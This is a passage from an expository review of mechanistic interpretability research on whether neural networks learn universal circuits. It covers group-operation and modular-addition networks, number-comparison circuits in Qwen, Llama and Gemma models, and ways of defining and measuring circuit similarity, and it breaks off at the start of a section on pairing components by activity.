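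In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, the activity of more than 99% of hidden units varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across all inputs. For the vast majority of these units, activity was almost constant within each coset. The representation account does not predict this pattern. The coset account can also explain most of the earlier evidence, because the number of cosets that two elements share correlates with the trace in the representation algorithm, so both accounts predict similar logits.

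An intervention helped to distinguish the coset account from the representation account. The team replaced each ReLU with the absolute value, so that a unit would respond to any nonzero sum. If the units detect cosets, this change should make them better at it. The loss did fall, while accuracy stayed at 100%. The representation account gives no reason to expect an improvement.

The disagreement also changes how much the networks seem to vary. Stander and colleagues found circuits for one subgroup that behaved identically but matched one representation in some runs and a different one in others. These count as two solutions if circuits are classified by representation, but as one if they are classified by coset.

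Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. The weights contain a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. In S₅, for example, the standard representation permutes five evenly spaced vectors. This helps explain why one team saw representations and the other saw units that take only a few discrete values.

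They also proposed a stricter test of an explanation. A correct explanation of a network's mechanism should make it possible to prove that the network is accurate without trying every input. Using their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their S₅ networks, three times faster than by checking every input. They could not obtain any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. But they could not prove 95% accuracy for the other 55% of networks, so their explanation may still be incomplete.

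### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is the clock-face task with any number n in place of 12. Nanda and colleagues (2023) had found that a small transformer solved it by adding angles. Chughtai and colleagues recognised this method as a special case of their algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called it the clock and reported a second solution, the pizza, in networks with nearly the same design.

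Both place the numbers 0 to n − 1 around a circle. How far apart consecutive numbers are depends on a frequency k, and a network usually has several circles with different frequencies. The clock adds the angles of the two inputs and scores each candidate answer c by how close it is to the total. The pizza averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle. Their scores are:

clock(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

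pizza(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

With n = 12, k = 1 and inputs 5 and 9, the clock's score is cos(2π(14 − c)/12), which peaks at 1 when c = 2. The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score 0.87. For the pizza, the points for 5 and 9 lie at 150° and 270°, and their average lies at 210°, halfway from the centre to the edge. This multiplies every score by |cos(2π(5 − 9)/24)| = 0.5, so 2 is still the highest-scoring answer, but its score is 0.5 instead of 1.

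Other inputs with the same answer give the pizza a different signal:

| Inputs | Difference | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the two points are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle and no direction remains. In the experiments n was 59, so no two points were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite inputs caused the same problem. Circles with other frequencies compensate, because different pairs are opposite on each. A pizza network was correct on 32.8% of inputs with only one circle left and on 91.4% with three. A clock network with three circles was correct on all of them.

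The two algorithms also use different operations. The clock algorithm needs multiplication, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. The pizza algorithm needs to double an angle. In the example, the average points towards 7, which is half of 14, and doubling its angle of 210° gives 420°, the direction of 2. The network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute each absolute value.

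Zhong and colleagues based two tests on these differences. The first measures how much the logit of the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs, from 0 (it depends only on the difference) to 1 (it doesn't depend on the difference at all). A typical pizza network scored 0.17 and a typical clock network 0.85. The second test compares how the logits respond to small changes in each input. The responses were 99% similar in the pizza network and 33% similar in the clock network.

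To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, *The Clock and the Pizza* introduced a setting that blends normal attention with a fixed version that weights both inputs equally. Networks near the fixed end mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those near the normal end mostly learned the clock. The transition was fairly sharp, and in wider networks it occurred closer to normal attention. Some networks near the boundary may combine both algorithms. This variation is easier to explain than the choice of representations in S₅ because it follows partly from the network's design.

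There may also be more than two solutions. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task met the team's strict criterion for circular input vectors, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks largely unexplained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. That may be right, but the comparison of clocks and pizzas covers only networks that met the criterion.

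### One algorithm at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one abstract algorithm. The paper models this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how several remainders can together identify a number exactly. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number from 0 to 90 belongs to both cosets.

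The theorem needs a modulus that can be split into smaller factors, and a prime such as 59 cannot be. The networks instead use what the team calls approximate cosets. A hidden unit with a given frequency responds most strongly to one number and more weakly to its neighbours on that frequency's circle. Its response only narrows down the answer, but responses at several frequencies together identify one number.

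The clock-face example shows how the clues combine. With frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.87, so the lead is small. With frequency 5, the right answer again scores 1, but those neighbours score −0.87. When the two scores are added, the right answer gets 2, its neighbours get 0, and no wrong answer gets more than 1.

The team proves that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of n. Its measurements fit this for clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. The team also tested whether the hidden units are simple waves by replacing them with fitted curves in networks of one to four layers. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula than the first layer. When n was 66, which is not prime, the networks preferred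 frequencies that produce exact cosets, as expected if they approximate the theorem.

This is good evidence for a shared strategy, but it doesn't show that clocks and pizzas are the same circuit. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits may compute the clues. They compare this to two programmers implementing the same search algorithm with different data structures.

One of the team's own findings is also hard to reconcile with a single account. A network with one hidden layer and no learned input vectors uses every available frequency, about n/2 of them. Adding learned input vectors or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful. The team does not know why, and considers the possibility that the networks are learning something significantly different that everyone has missed.

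Most of the same researchers went further in a second paper. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock does not arise in practice, and that networks with normal attention compute the same thing as pizzas. Their argument starts from the sum that a first-layer unit computes before its ReLU:

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

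Here θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two inputs, and φ and φ′ are the unit's learned offsets. If the offsets are equal, the expression depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, so all the units with that frequency depend only on a position inside a disc, as in the pizza. If the offsets are unrelated, the units preserve both angles separately, and the possible combinations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the clock, which keeps only the sum of the angles.

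Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and found the disc in both attention designs. They also examined the example clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in the first-layer sums for the frequency examined, and the points formed the same disc. A network that received the two inputs side by side instead of combined formed a torus. Because the disc is a flattened version of the torus, the team places all the designs in one class and suggests that universality might mean learning either a common shape or a flattened version of it.

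This weakens the case that clocks and pizzas are unrelated, but some differences may remain. The disc describes the input to the first hidden layer, whereas the 2023 test with scores of 0.17 and 0.85 concerned the final logits. Two networks could share the disc and still differ in how strongly their answers depend on the difference between the inputs. Networks with the two attention designs also differed statistically in the new data, though the difference was small compared with the gap between them and the torus network. Because the two papers share most of their authors, the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

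### Choosing a level of description

Much of this dispute is about how abstractly to describe an algorithm. Two networks that add modulo 59 can use different frequencies and combine their inputs differently, and still both find the answer by looking for the number that fits several imprecise clues. Whether they count as using the same algorithm depends on how much of this detail the description includes. Any two accurate networks match if both are described only as "adding modulo 59", so a match means little unless the description also predicts something that was not already obvious.

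The descriptions discussed here predict different things. The account based on approximate cosets predicts roughly how many frequencies a new network will use as n grows, but not which frequencies it will use or which inputs will produce a weak signal. The pizza account does predict the weak inputs, given the network's frequencies. An engineer who wants to know where a network might fail therefore needs the more detailed description, and networks vary more at that level. *Math for AI safety* makes a similar point about groups, that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm training happened to find.

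### From toy networks to language models

These experiments matter for language models mainly as a counterexample, because they show that two networks with the same design and training data can both solve a task perfectly and still differ internally. Anyone arguing for strong universality in general has to explain why this would not also happen in larger networks.

A defender of convergence could reasonably reply that if harder tasks have fewer solutions, we should expect the most variation on a small arithmetic task. A language model also has to perform thousands of tasks with the same components, which may rule out many solutions that would work for one task alone. The toy results can't settle this, because none of the networks had to share its components between tasks. Chughtai and colleagues say they did not explore whether their findings apply to larger models on practical tasks, and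 Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues limit their findings to modular addition.

The results on method probably transfer better to language models. Stander and colleagues could test every possible input to a small network, on a task that mathematicians understand completely, and they still disagreed with an earlier team about what the network computes. Researchers can test a language model on only a sample of inputs and have no such theory of its task, so a claim that two models use the same or different algorithms needs at least as much testing.

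Weak universality is also harder to test in language models. Mathematicians have a complete list of the irreducible representations of S₅, so a network that used something else would stand out, as the coset results did. Nobody has a comparable list for indirect object identification or for comparing two numbers. Without one, a researcher who finds an unfamiliar circuit can add it to the stock, and the weak view risks becoming compatible with any result. To avoid this, its defenders would have to name the possible solutions in advance, then check whether new models use only those.

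## The case that circuits belong to families: number comparison in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

If networks can learn only a limited number of solutions to a task, something must determine which one each network learns. For modular addition, the attention design strongly influenced whether a small network learned the clock or the pizza algorithm. If a language model's family has a similar influence, a circuit found in one Qwen model should recur in other Qwen models, but not necessarily in Llama models.

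*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, ACL 2026 Student Research Workshop) tested this directly by comparing how six models decide which of two numbers is larger. It reports a consistent circuit in four Qwen models that did not carry over to a Llama or a Gemma model, but its tables support only part of that contrast.

### GPT-2's greater-than circuit

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) had already made number comparison a standard task in circuit research. It tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Across 10,000 such sentences, the model gave later years 81.7 percentage points more probability than the other years.

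To find the circuit, they used path patching with a corrupted prompt in which the war starts in 1701. Almost any end year is valid after 1701, so a component that receives this input stops helping the model to rule out years up to 32. The circuit they found has two parts:

- **Seven attention heads** in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year and pass it to the last position.
- **Four MLP blocks**, in layers 8 to 11, make the comparison. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year. MLP 11 favours roughly the first 50 of those years, and MLP 8 works mainly through the other three.

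The probability difference was still 72.7 points, about nine-tenths of the original, when everything outside the circuit received the corrupted input, but it fell to −36.6 when the circuit received that input instead. The ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons together produced a rough version of the comparison, though no single neuron made the comparison alone.

GPT-2 does not use this circuit for every comparison. It uses nearly the same one for a price that "ranges from $1732 to $17", but a different set of heads and MLPs for "1732 is smaller than 17", a prompt it completes incorrectly. It also uses the circuit where it shouldn't, predicting a later year even when the prompt gives the year a war ended and the model has to complete the year it started. A circuit found with one prompt may not be the model's only way to compare numbers, which limits what comparing models on a single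 prompt can show.

### The circuit in Qwen2.5-3b

Bhardia and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", which the model should complete with "Yes" or "No". The six models have between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. All six were at least 98% accurate, so any internal differences are between models that can do the task.

The team examined Qwen2.5-3b most closely. They first patched each attention head at the last position and scored it by how much this changed the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. Head 24.5 (layer 24, head 5, counting from zero) scored highest at 0.37, followed by head 24.7 at 0.20, while the next head scored only 0.07. The same ten heads scored highest for two-digit and four-digit numbers, and nine of them were also in the top ten for eight-digit numbers.

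Path patching then showed where these two heads get their information. The strongest sender was head 20.12, with path scores of 0.15 into head 24.5 and 0.10 into head 24.7. Head 20.12 received information from head 19.0, with a score of 0.08.

The team traced the signal onwards with direct logit attribution, which applies the model's output weights to a single component's output to show how strongly that component directly pushes the output towards one answer. The two neurons with the largest effects were neuron 9475 in layer 30, which pushes towards "Yes", and neuron 8338 in layer 31, which pushes towards "No". Head 24.5 contributed most to the "Yes" neuron, and head 24.7 contributed most to the "No" neuron.

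Patching shows that a head matters but not whether it creates the answer or passes it on. To find out, the team used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They projected the vectors from all the prompts onto the top two directions and checked whether the "Yes" and "No" prompts formed separate groups. If the groups overlap before a head's layer and separate after it, the head may have created the answer.

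They also tried steering, adding multiples of a head's first principal component to the model's activations. If the answer changes, later layers respond to that direction. But steering could change the answer whether the head computes it or only relays it, so this test can't distinguish the two.

### What recurs in the other Qwen models

Head 24.5 is 67% of the way through Qwen2.5-3b, with 24 of the model's 36 layers before it. The top heads in the other three Qwen models are at similar depths, 61% of the way through Qwen3-1.7b and Qwen3-4b and 64% through Qwen2.5-7b. In Qwen2.5-7b, the vectors for "Yes" and "No" prompts overlap as they enter layer 18, where the top head is, and separate in later layers. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that a small set of heads writes the answer in Qwen models.

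The connections are also partly similar. In Qwen3-1.7b, head 15.9 feeds the two highest-scoring heads, 17.1 and 17.11, much as head 20.12 feeds the top pair in Qwen2.5-3b. The other two models have a different pattern, in which a head in an earlier layer feeds two heads in later layers.

The strength of the connections varies much more. The strongest path in each model's table scores:

- 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7b
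- 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3b
- 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7b
- 0.02 in Qwen3-4b

The first of these is more than 20 times the last. In Qwen2.5-7b, the strongest sender to the top head is in layer 0, where no head can have read the result of an earlier comparison. In Qwen2.5-3b, by contrast, the sender is four layers before the heads it feeds.

Some of the head numbers are also inconsistent. The top head in Qwen2.5-7b is 18.15 in the tables, although 18.5 also appears in the text. In Qwen3-4b, head 22.5 ranks first in the patching table, but the path table lists paths through 22.6, which is not in the patching table's top ten. If 22.6 is a misprint for 22.5, the path scores still describe the top head. Otherwise, they describe a head that the patching results gave little reason to study.

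The neuron results cover only Qwen2.5-3b and Qwen3-1.7b, which match only partly. Qwen3-1.7b also has a strong "Yes" neuron whose largest contribution comes from a top head, 17.11. But its strongest "No" neuron depends most on head 17.9, which is not among the ten highest-scoring heads. So the evidence for a consistent Qwen circuit is good for the depth of the main heads but weaker for the connections between components.

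### What differs in Llama and Gemma

The highest-scoring head is 15.4 in Llama3-8b and 25.8 in Gemma2-9b. In both models, the "Yes" and "No" prompts have separated before that head's layer. They are distinct in Llama by the input to layer 13, while in Gemma they begin to separate around layer 18 and move further apart in later layers. The heads that patching identified therefore cannot have created the signal that separates the prompts, and Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these heads propagate and amplify it.

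They also report that the top heads in these two models do not stand out sharply from the rest, and infer that the computation is spread over many heads. They therefore did not do path patching or look for important neurons in either model, since both methods work best with a clear set of heads to start from. They did find that models of different sizes behaved similarly in one way, remaining sensitive to the most significant digit.

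### How well the tables support the contrast

The ratio of the top head's patching score to the third head's is a simple measure of how concentrated the computation is. It does not depend on the overall size of a model's scores. The table uses the paper's results for four-digit numbers.

| Model | Top head | Its score | Top ÷ second | Top ÷ third | Depth of top head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3b | 24.5 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 67% |
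| Qwen3-1.7b | 17.1 | 0.32 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 61% |
| Qwen3-4b | 22.5 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 18.15 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 64% |
| Llama3-8b | 15.4 | 0.23 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 47% |
| Gemma2-9b | 25.8 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 60% |

"Distributed" is a fair description of Gemma, whose top three heads have low, nearly equal scores, but not of Llama. Llama's top head has a larger lead over the third than in three of the four Qwen models, and its lead over the second is the largest of all six models. By this measure, Llama was a better candidate for path patching than most of the models on which the team used it.

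The models group differently by the depth of their top head. Gemma's is at 60% depth, close to the Qwen models' top heads, and Llama's is much earlier than the others.

Only one measure divides the models as the paper does, the depth at which the two answers first separate. This happens 41% of the way through Llama and 43% of the way through Gemma, compared with 64% in Qwen3-4b and 68% in Qwen2.5-7b. But Llama and Gemma come from different developers, so if every family had its own circuit, we would expect them to differ from each other as well as from Qwen. With only one Llama model and one Gemma model, we can't tell whether their similarity is a coincidence.

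### Where Qwen2.5-7B makes the comparison

The remaining contrast, that Qwen's top heads create the answer while those in Llama and Gemma pass it on, depends on which position in the prompt one examines. The PCA plots show the last position, but a model could also work out the answer at an earlier position and move it to the end later.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found this kind of arrangement in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their prompts gave an example and then asked for a maximum, as in "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The mechanism they describe works as follows:

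1. A head in layer 14 copies information about the size of the first number to the position of the second.
2. The residual stream adds this to what it already holds about the second number. The relevant part of the vector is then x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and each f converts a number into a distance along its direction.
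3. Neurons in layer 14's MLP make local comparisons, each over a limited range of numbers.
4. Neurons in layer 15's MLP combine these into a single signal for which number is larger.

Twelve neurons, six in each layer, carry out much of the last two steps. When the team froze them, patching the two number directions had much less effect on the answer. The signal encodes which position holds the larger number, but not its value. When the team patched activations from the pair (60, 10) into a run on (3, 10), the model output 3, because the patched signal marked the first number as the larger one.

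The comparison is therefore complete at the second number by the end of layer 15. The four highest-scoring heads that Bhardia and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7b are in layers 18 and 20. In a three-number version of the task, Hindupur and colleagues found that the answer becomes usable at the last position mainly in layer 20. This suggests that Qwen's top heads could also be passing on an answer the model has already computed.

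The two studies used different prompts, and in GPT-2 a change of wording can change the circuit. Bhardia and colleagues also do not specify whether their Qwen models were instruction-tuned. Looking for the answer at the second number in all six models, using the "Is 1923 > 1987?" prompts, would test whether the circuits differ by family.

If the mechanism is the same on those prompts, Qwen2.5-7b and Llama may differ mostly in timing, since the answer still becomes visible at the last position much earlier in Llama. That would be a smaller difference than Bhardia and colleagues describe.

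Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-2 small are also broadly similar in that attention heads move information about the numbers and MLP neurons compare them. GPT-2 makes the comparison at the last position, where it has to choose among a hundred possible endings, while Qwen makes it at the second number. This is some evidence that the two families share a motif, but the tasks are too different to establish that the circuits match.

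### What PCA can miss

PCA has a second weakness, which applies even at the last position. It finds the directions with the most variation, but a model may store the answer along a direction with very little. The "Yes" and "No" prompts can therefore overlap in a plot of the top two components even when one of the thousands of other dimensions separates them. This makes the early separation in Llama and Gemma more informative than the lack of separation in Qwen.

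Hindupur and colleagues ran into this problem in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At the first number's position, principal components had little effect on the answer, so they trained a direction that did. On held-out examples, patching along that single direction changed the answer as intended 94% of the time. They acknowledge that a trained direction can work through a shortcut the model does not normally use, and that their patching mostly shows which parts are sufficient, not which are necessary.

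Trained probes can also read the results of number comparisons from the activations of Qwen and Llama models. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the right answer from the activations at the last token. The classifier was 98.9% accurate for Qwen3-8B and 94.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although the models answered correctly only 70% and 55% of the time.

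But a model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read from it, as the models' own wrong answers suggest and as Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, Hanna and colleagues found that PCA arranged GPT-2's representations of years in order, but removing the PCA dimensions barely affected performance. To establish when an answer first appears, researchers would need to train a probe at every layer of each model and then test by intervention whether the model relies on what the probe finds.

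### Families or individual models?

Even if the internal differences are real, the study doesn't show that family causes them. It includes only one Llama and one Gemma, too few to test whether circuits recur within either family. Both models are also instruction-tuned and larger than all four Qwen models. The contrast could come from size or instruction tuning, or from differences in architecture, tokenizer or training data.

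An earlier study gives limited independent support for a difference between Qwen and Llama. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked three models questions such as whether one famous person was born before another. They used a supervised method to find a direction that encodes birth years, shifted the activations along it at the second person's name, and counted how many answers changed.

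The effect peaked once across the layers of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, but twice in Qwen2.5-7B, around layers 3 and 12. Llama and Mistral come from different developers, so this result again separates Qwen from the others but doesn't show that each family has its own pattern. El-Shangiti and colleagues suggest that the number of layers may be responsible, since Qwen has 28 and the other two have 32. Qwen also answered the comparison questions poorly, with accuracy between 4% and 58% depending on the wording, so the second peak may be weak evidence of how it compares numbers when it succeeds.

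Bhardia and colleagues acknowledge that their tools work best when a model uses a few localised, interpretable components. Llama and Gemma may compare numbers using a circuit that is spread over many components or shares its components with other tasks. The researchers maintain that their result against universality holds anyway.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows, because failing to find a circuit with one set of methods doesn't show that a model works differently. The results do show that a description of Qwen's top heads can't simply be applied to Llama or Gemma. A natural next step would be to run path patching on Llama's head 15.4, which stands out clearly enough to start from. The answer first becomes visible in Llama between the inputs to layers 12 and 13, so the components in layer 12 would be the first to check. Only one of layer 12's attention heads is in Llama's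 top ten, and it ranks tenth, so the MLP block may be responsible, as it is for comparisons in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

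## What "the same circuit" can mean

Two researchers can agree on every measurement of two models and still disagree about whether the models share a circuit, because they use the term differently. One may mean that both models complete the task in the same way, while the other may mean that their attention heads and the connections between them match. Some of the dispute between the four views comes from this difference.

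### The same job and the same parts

Two circuits are functionally the same if they do the same job, even if they are built differently or are in different parts of the network. They are structurally the same if each component of one has a counterpart in the other and the counterparts connect in corresponding ways.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, gives a clear example of circuits with the same function but different structures. In its tests on the IOI task, search methods based on gradient estimates recovered heads from the standard circuit. Another method, CD-T, found an equally faithful circuit that contained none of those heads.

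Different models can also do the same task with different circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites earlier studies in which GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium used the same circuit for the IOI task, while Pythia models of all sizes shared a different one.

Even functional sameness depends on the test. *CircuitKIT* also extracted twelve circuits, one for each of two tasks in six model families. The circuits scored nearly the same on a patching test. But when the toolkit set everything outside each circuit to zero, the scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 for Phi-2, both on IOI. The paper attributes this spread to a known weakness of the second test, whose results depend heavily on what replaces the missing activity.

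Circuits with similar structures can also have different functions, because a circuit diagram shows which components take part but not what they compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 medium in which the circuits for IOI and a task called Colored Objects shared about 78% of their attention heads. In Colored Objects, the model reads a list of coloured objects and must name the colour of one of them. Both tasks involve choosing a word from the prompt and copying it, so the same copying heads can be used for both.

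Coarse components make this kind of overlap more likely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks within the same model and found that they shared a core of mostly MLP blocks. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two circuits can include the same block but use different neurons in it.

A head can also keep its role while the signals it uses change. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared IOI sentences beginning "When John and Mary" with sentences beginning "When Mary and John". Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is a name mover for both, but the two signals that determine where it attends differed between the word orders. One signal was almost unrelated across the two orders, and the other pointed in partly opposite directions. A diagram of only heads and their roles would not show this difference.

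### Four notions of universality

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four notions of universality, each at a different level of abstraction:

- **Functional** universality means that networks, or parts of them, produce the same outputs from the same inputs.
- **Algorithmic** universality means that they do so by the same steps. For example, transformers trained to sort strings might all learn the same sorting algorithm.
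- **Representational** universality means that their activations contain the same information, such as how far into the text each token is.
- **Implementation** universality means that individual components do the same specialised work, as when several models each have an induction head or a neuron that responds to French.

Whether Pythia and Mamba learn the same circuit depends on which notion of "the same" is used. On repeated sequences, the two models match functionally, and their algorithms match in outline. Their representations overlap substantially but not completely. Mamba has no attention heads, so implementation universality fails at that level.

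Gurnee and colleagues point out that whether two circuits are the same under these notions is rarely a yes-or-no question, since two computations can be formally identical or share only a general motif. Anyone claiming universality also has to specify what varies between the models. Gurnee and colleagues varied only the seed, which they assume is the smallest change, to estimate how much similarity to expect under larger changes.

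Evidence for one notion doesn't necessarily support another. Two networks that carry out the same algorithm without errors produce the same outputs, but different algorithms can also produce the same outputs. Shared representations guarantee neither the same algorithm nor the same outputs, because a model may not use the information it contains, as the number-comparison probes of Yuchi and colleagues suggested.

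Structural sameness is stricter than implementation universality because it also requires matching connections. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) makes a related distinction. Researchers often assume that heads with the same attention pattern recur across models, but saying that the same circuit recurs is a stronger claim, because two heads could attend to the same word and write different information about it. Olsson and colleagues examined both the weights that control where a head attends and those that control what it writes, which they say extends their claim about induction heads to the level of circuits.

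### Trott's five axes

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) starts from a similar problem in neuroscience. No two brains are identical, but researchers can still generalise about cell types by comparing features such as gene expression, connections and activity patterns over time. Trott proposes five axes along which circuits in different models might correspond, and uses induction heads as an example.

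| Axis | What the circuits have in common | Do induction heads correspond? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Their components meet the same functional definition | Yes, in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training | Yes, with similar trajectories |
| Positional | They are in the same layer or at a similar relative depth | Yes, at similar relative depths |
| Relational | They interact with other components in similar ways | Yes, by definition |
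| Configurational | They occupy a corresponding region of weight space or activation space | Apparently untested |

The last entry comes from Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. He says he knows of no such study but may have missed one.

The relational entry is weaker evidence than it looks because an induction circuit is defined partly by its connection to a previous-token head, so a circuit without that connection would not count as one. To learn something from this axis, researchers would have to identify induction heads by their behaviour alone and then check which components supply their input.

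The same component can also count as universal on one axis but not on another. In Trott's measurements on Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token formed at consistent times but in less consistent places.

### Is function enough?

One objection to this framework is that only the functional axis matters. If two circuits do the same job, it may not seem to matter that one is in layer 5 and the other in layer 20, or that one formed earlier in training. Biologists similarly use the word "wing" for both birds and bats, although their wings evolved separately.

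Trott largely accepts this. He calls function the minimal standard and says it is probably the only axis strictly necessary to claim that two circuits implement the same function, but he defends the other axes as useful additions. If two circuits do the same job but form at different times, that difference may be related to another known difference between the models, such as size. Agreement on several axes also makes it more plausible that two circuits are alike and that the result is robust.

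Researchers can test function only on a limited set of prompts, which is another reason to look beyond it, though not one Trott gives. A second model could match GPT-2 small on ordinary IOI sentences but not share its weakness when the prompt repeats both names. If we knew that the second model also suppressed the repeated name, we would have a reason to expect the same errors.

How similar two circuits need to be therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. Knowing what a circuit does on the tested prompts is enough to predict how the model will behave on similar prompts. Predicting its behaviour on unfamiliar prompts also requires knowing something about the algorithm. Switching off a behaviour by editing a particular head requires knowing which head is responsible for it in that model, so a matching algorithm is not enough.

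### Counting overlap within one model

Within one model, measuring structural overlap is straightforward because head 9.9 is the same head in every circuit that contains it. The usual measure is the Jaccard index:

J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60. Together they contain 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 different edges, so their Jaccard index is J = 60/140 ≈ 0.43. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common. The same formula works with heads and MLP blocks in place of edges.

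A Jaccard index of 0.43 can mean that two circuits each share 60% of their edges with the other. The index also falls when the circuits differ in size. If a 100-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 300-edge circuit, the index is only 0.33.

A score also has to be compared with chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for a copying task from several Pythia models. With the settings they chose, the circuit in Pythia-70M kept 32.9% of the model's 1,324 edges, and the one in Pythia-1.4B kept 2.6% of 80,581. If each circuit keeps a fraction p of the edges, two random circuits have an expected index of about

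J = p / (2 − p)

This is 0.20 for Pythia-70M and 0.01 for Pythia-1.4B, so an index of 0.2 would be meaningless in the smaller model but would indicate substantial overlap in the larger one.

There is also an upper baseline, the agreement between repeated runs of the same search method. *CircuitKIT* repeated its search in the same model with different random seeds and compared which components the circuits contained. On IOI, the average Jaccard index was 0.83 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.81 for Gemma-2-2B. Two models with identical circuits would therefore be unlikely to reach 1 by this method.

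### The matching problem

Researchers can't compute the Jaccard index between circuits in different models until they decide which components correspond. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the network's output. Training from another seed can therefore put the same mechanism in a head with a different number.

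Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers with 16 heads each, and their graphs each have 80,581 edges. A program could match the edges by number and compute a Jaccard index, but the result would be meaningless because head 9.9 in one model has no special relation to head 9.9 in the other.

Most pairs of models don't have graphs of the same size. Pythia-160M's graph has 11,467 edges, and its copying circuit kept 12.2% of them, or about 1,400. The circuit in Pythia-70M has about 436. Even if all 436 had counterparts in the larger circuit, the index could not exceed 436/1,400, or 0.31. Graphs from different families may also contain different kinds of components, as Pythia's and Mamba's do.

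*A Implies B* (2024) found strikingly similar circuits for logical reasoning in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, but says it is unclear how to quantify that similarity rigorously. Researchers can pair components across models in several ways, but each relies on assumptions that affect how similar the models appear.

#### Pairing by role

The simplest approach is to work out what each head does and pair heads with the same role. *A Implies B* grouped heads into four families, such as heads that move the relevant rule to where the model needs it and "decision heads" that produce the answer. In one circuit, patching all 13 heads produced about 94% of the maximum change in the answer, while leaving out any one family almost eliminated the effect. These results are good evidence that each role matters in that model.

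Pairing by role works across architectures and tokenizers, but the result depends on how broadly researchers define the roles. A role as broad as "moves information to the last position" would match heads in almost any two transformers, while a precise description might match none. Researchers who look for the roles they found in one model may also miss a component that does something new in another.

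One head in a model can correspond to several in another. Bhardia and colleagues treat head 22.5 in Qwen3-4b as playing the same role as two heads, 24.5 and 24.7, in Qwen2.5-3b. This counts as a match by role but a difference in structure.

A head's attention pattern does not reliably show its role in a circuit. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports that in IOI, the type of attention pattern that carries the causal signal differs between models. A head in a new model could therefore attend as GPT-2's name movers do, even though the model's answer depends on heads of another type.

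#### Pairing by activity

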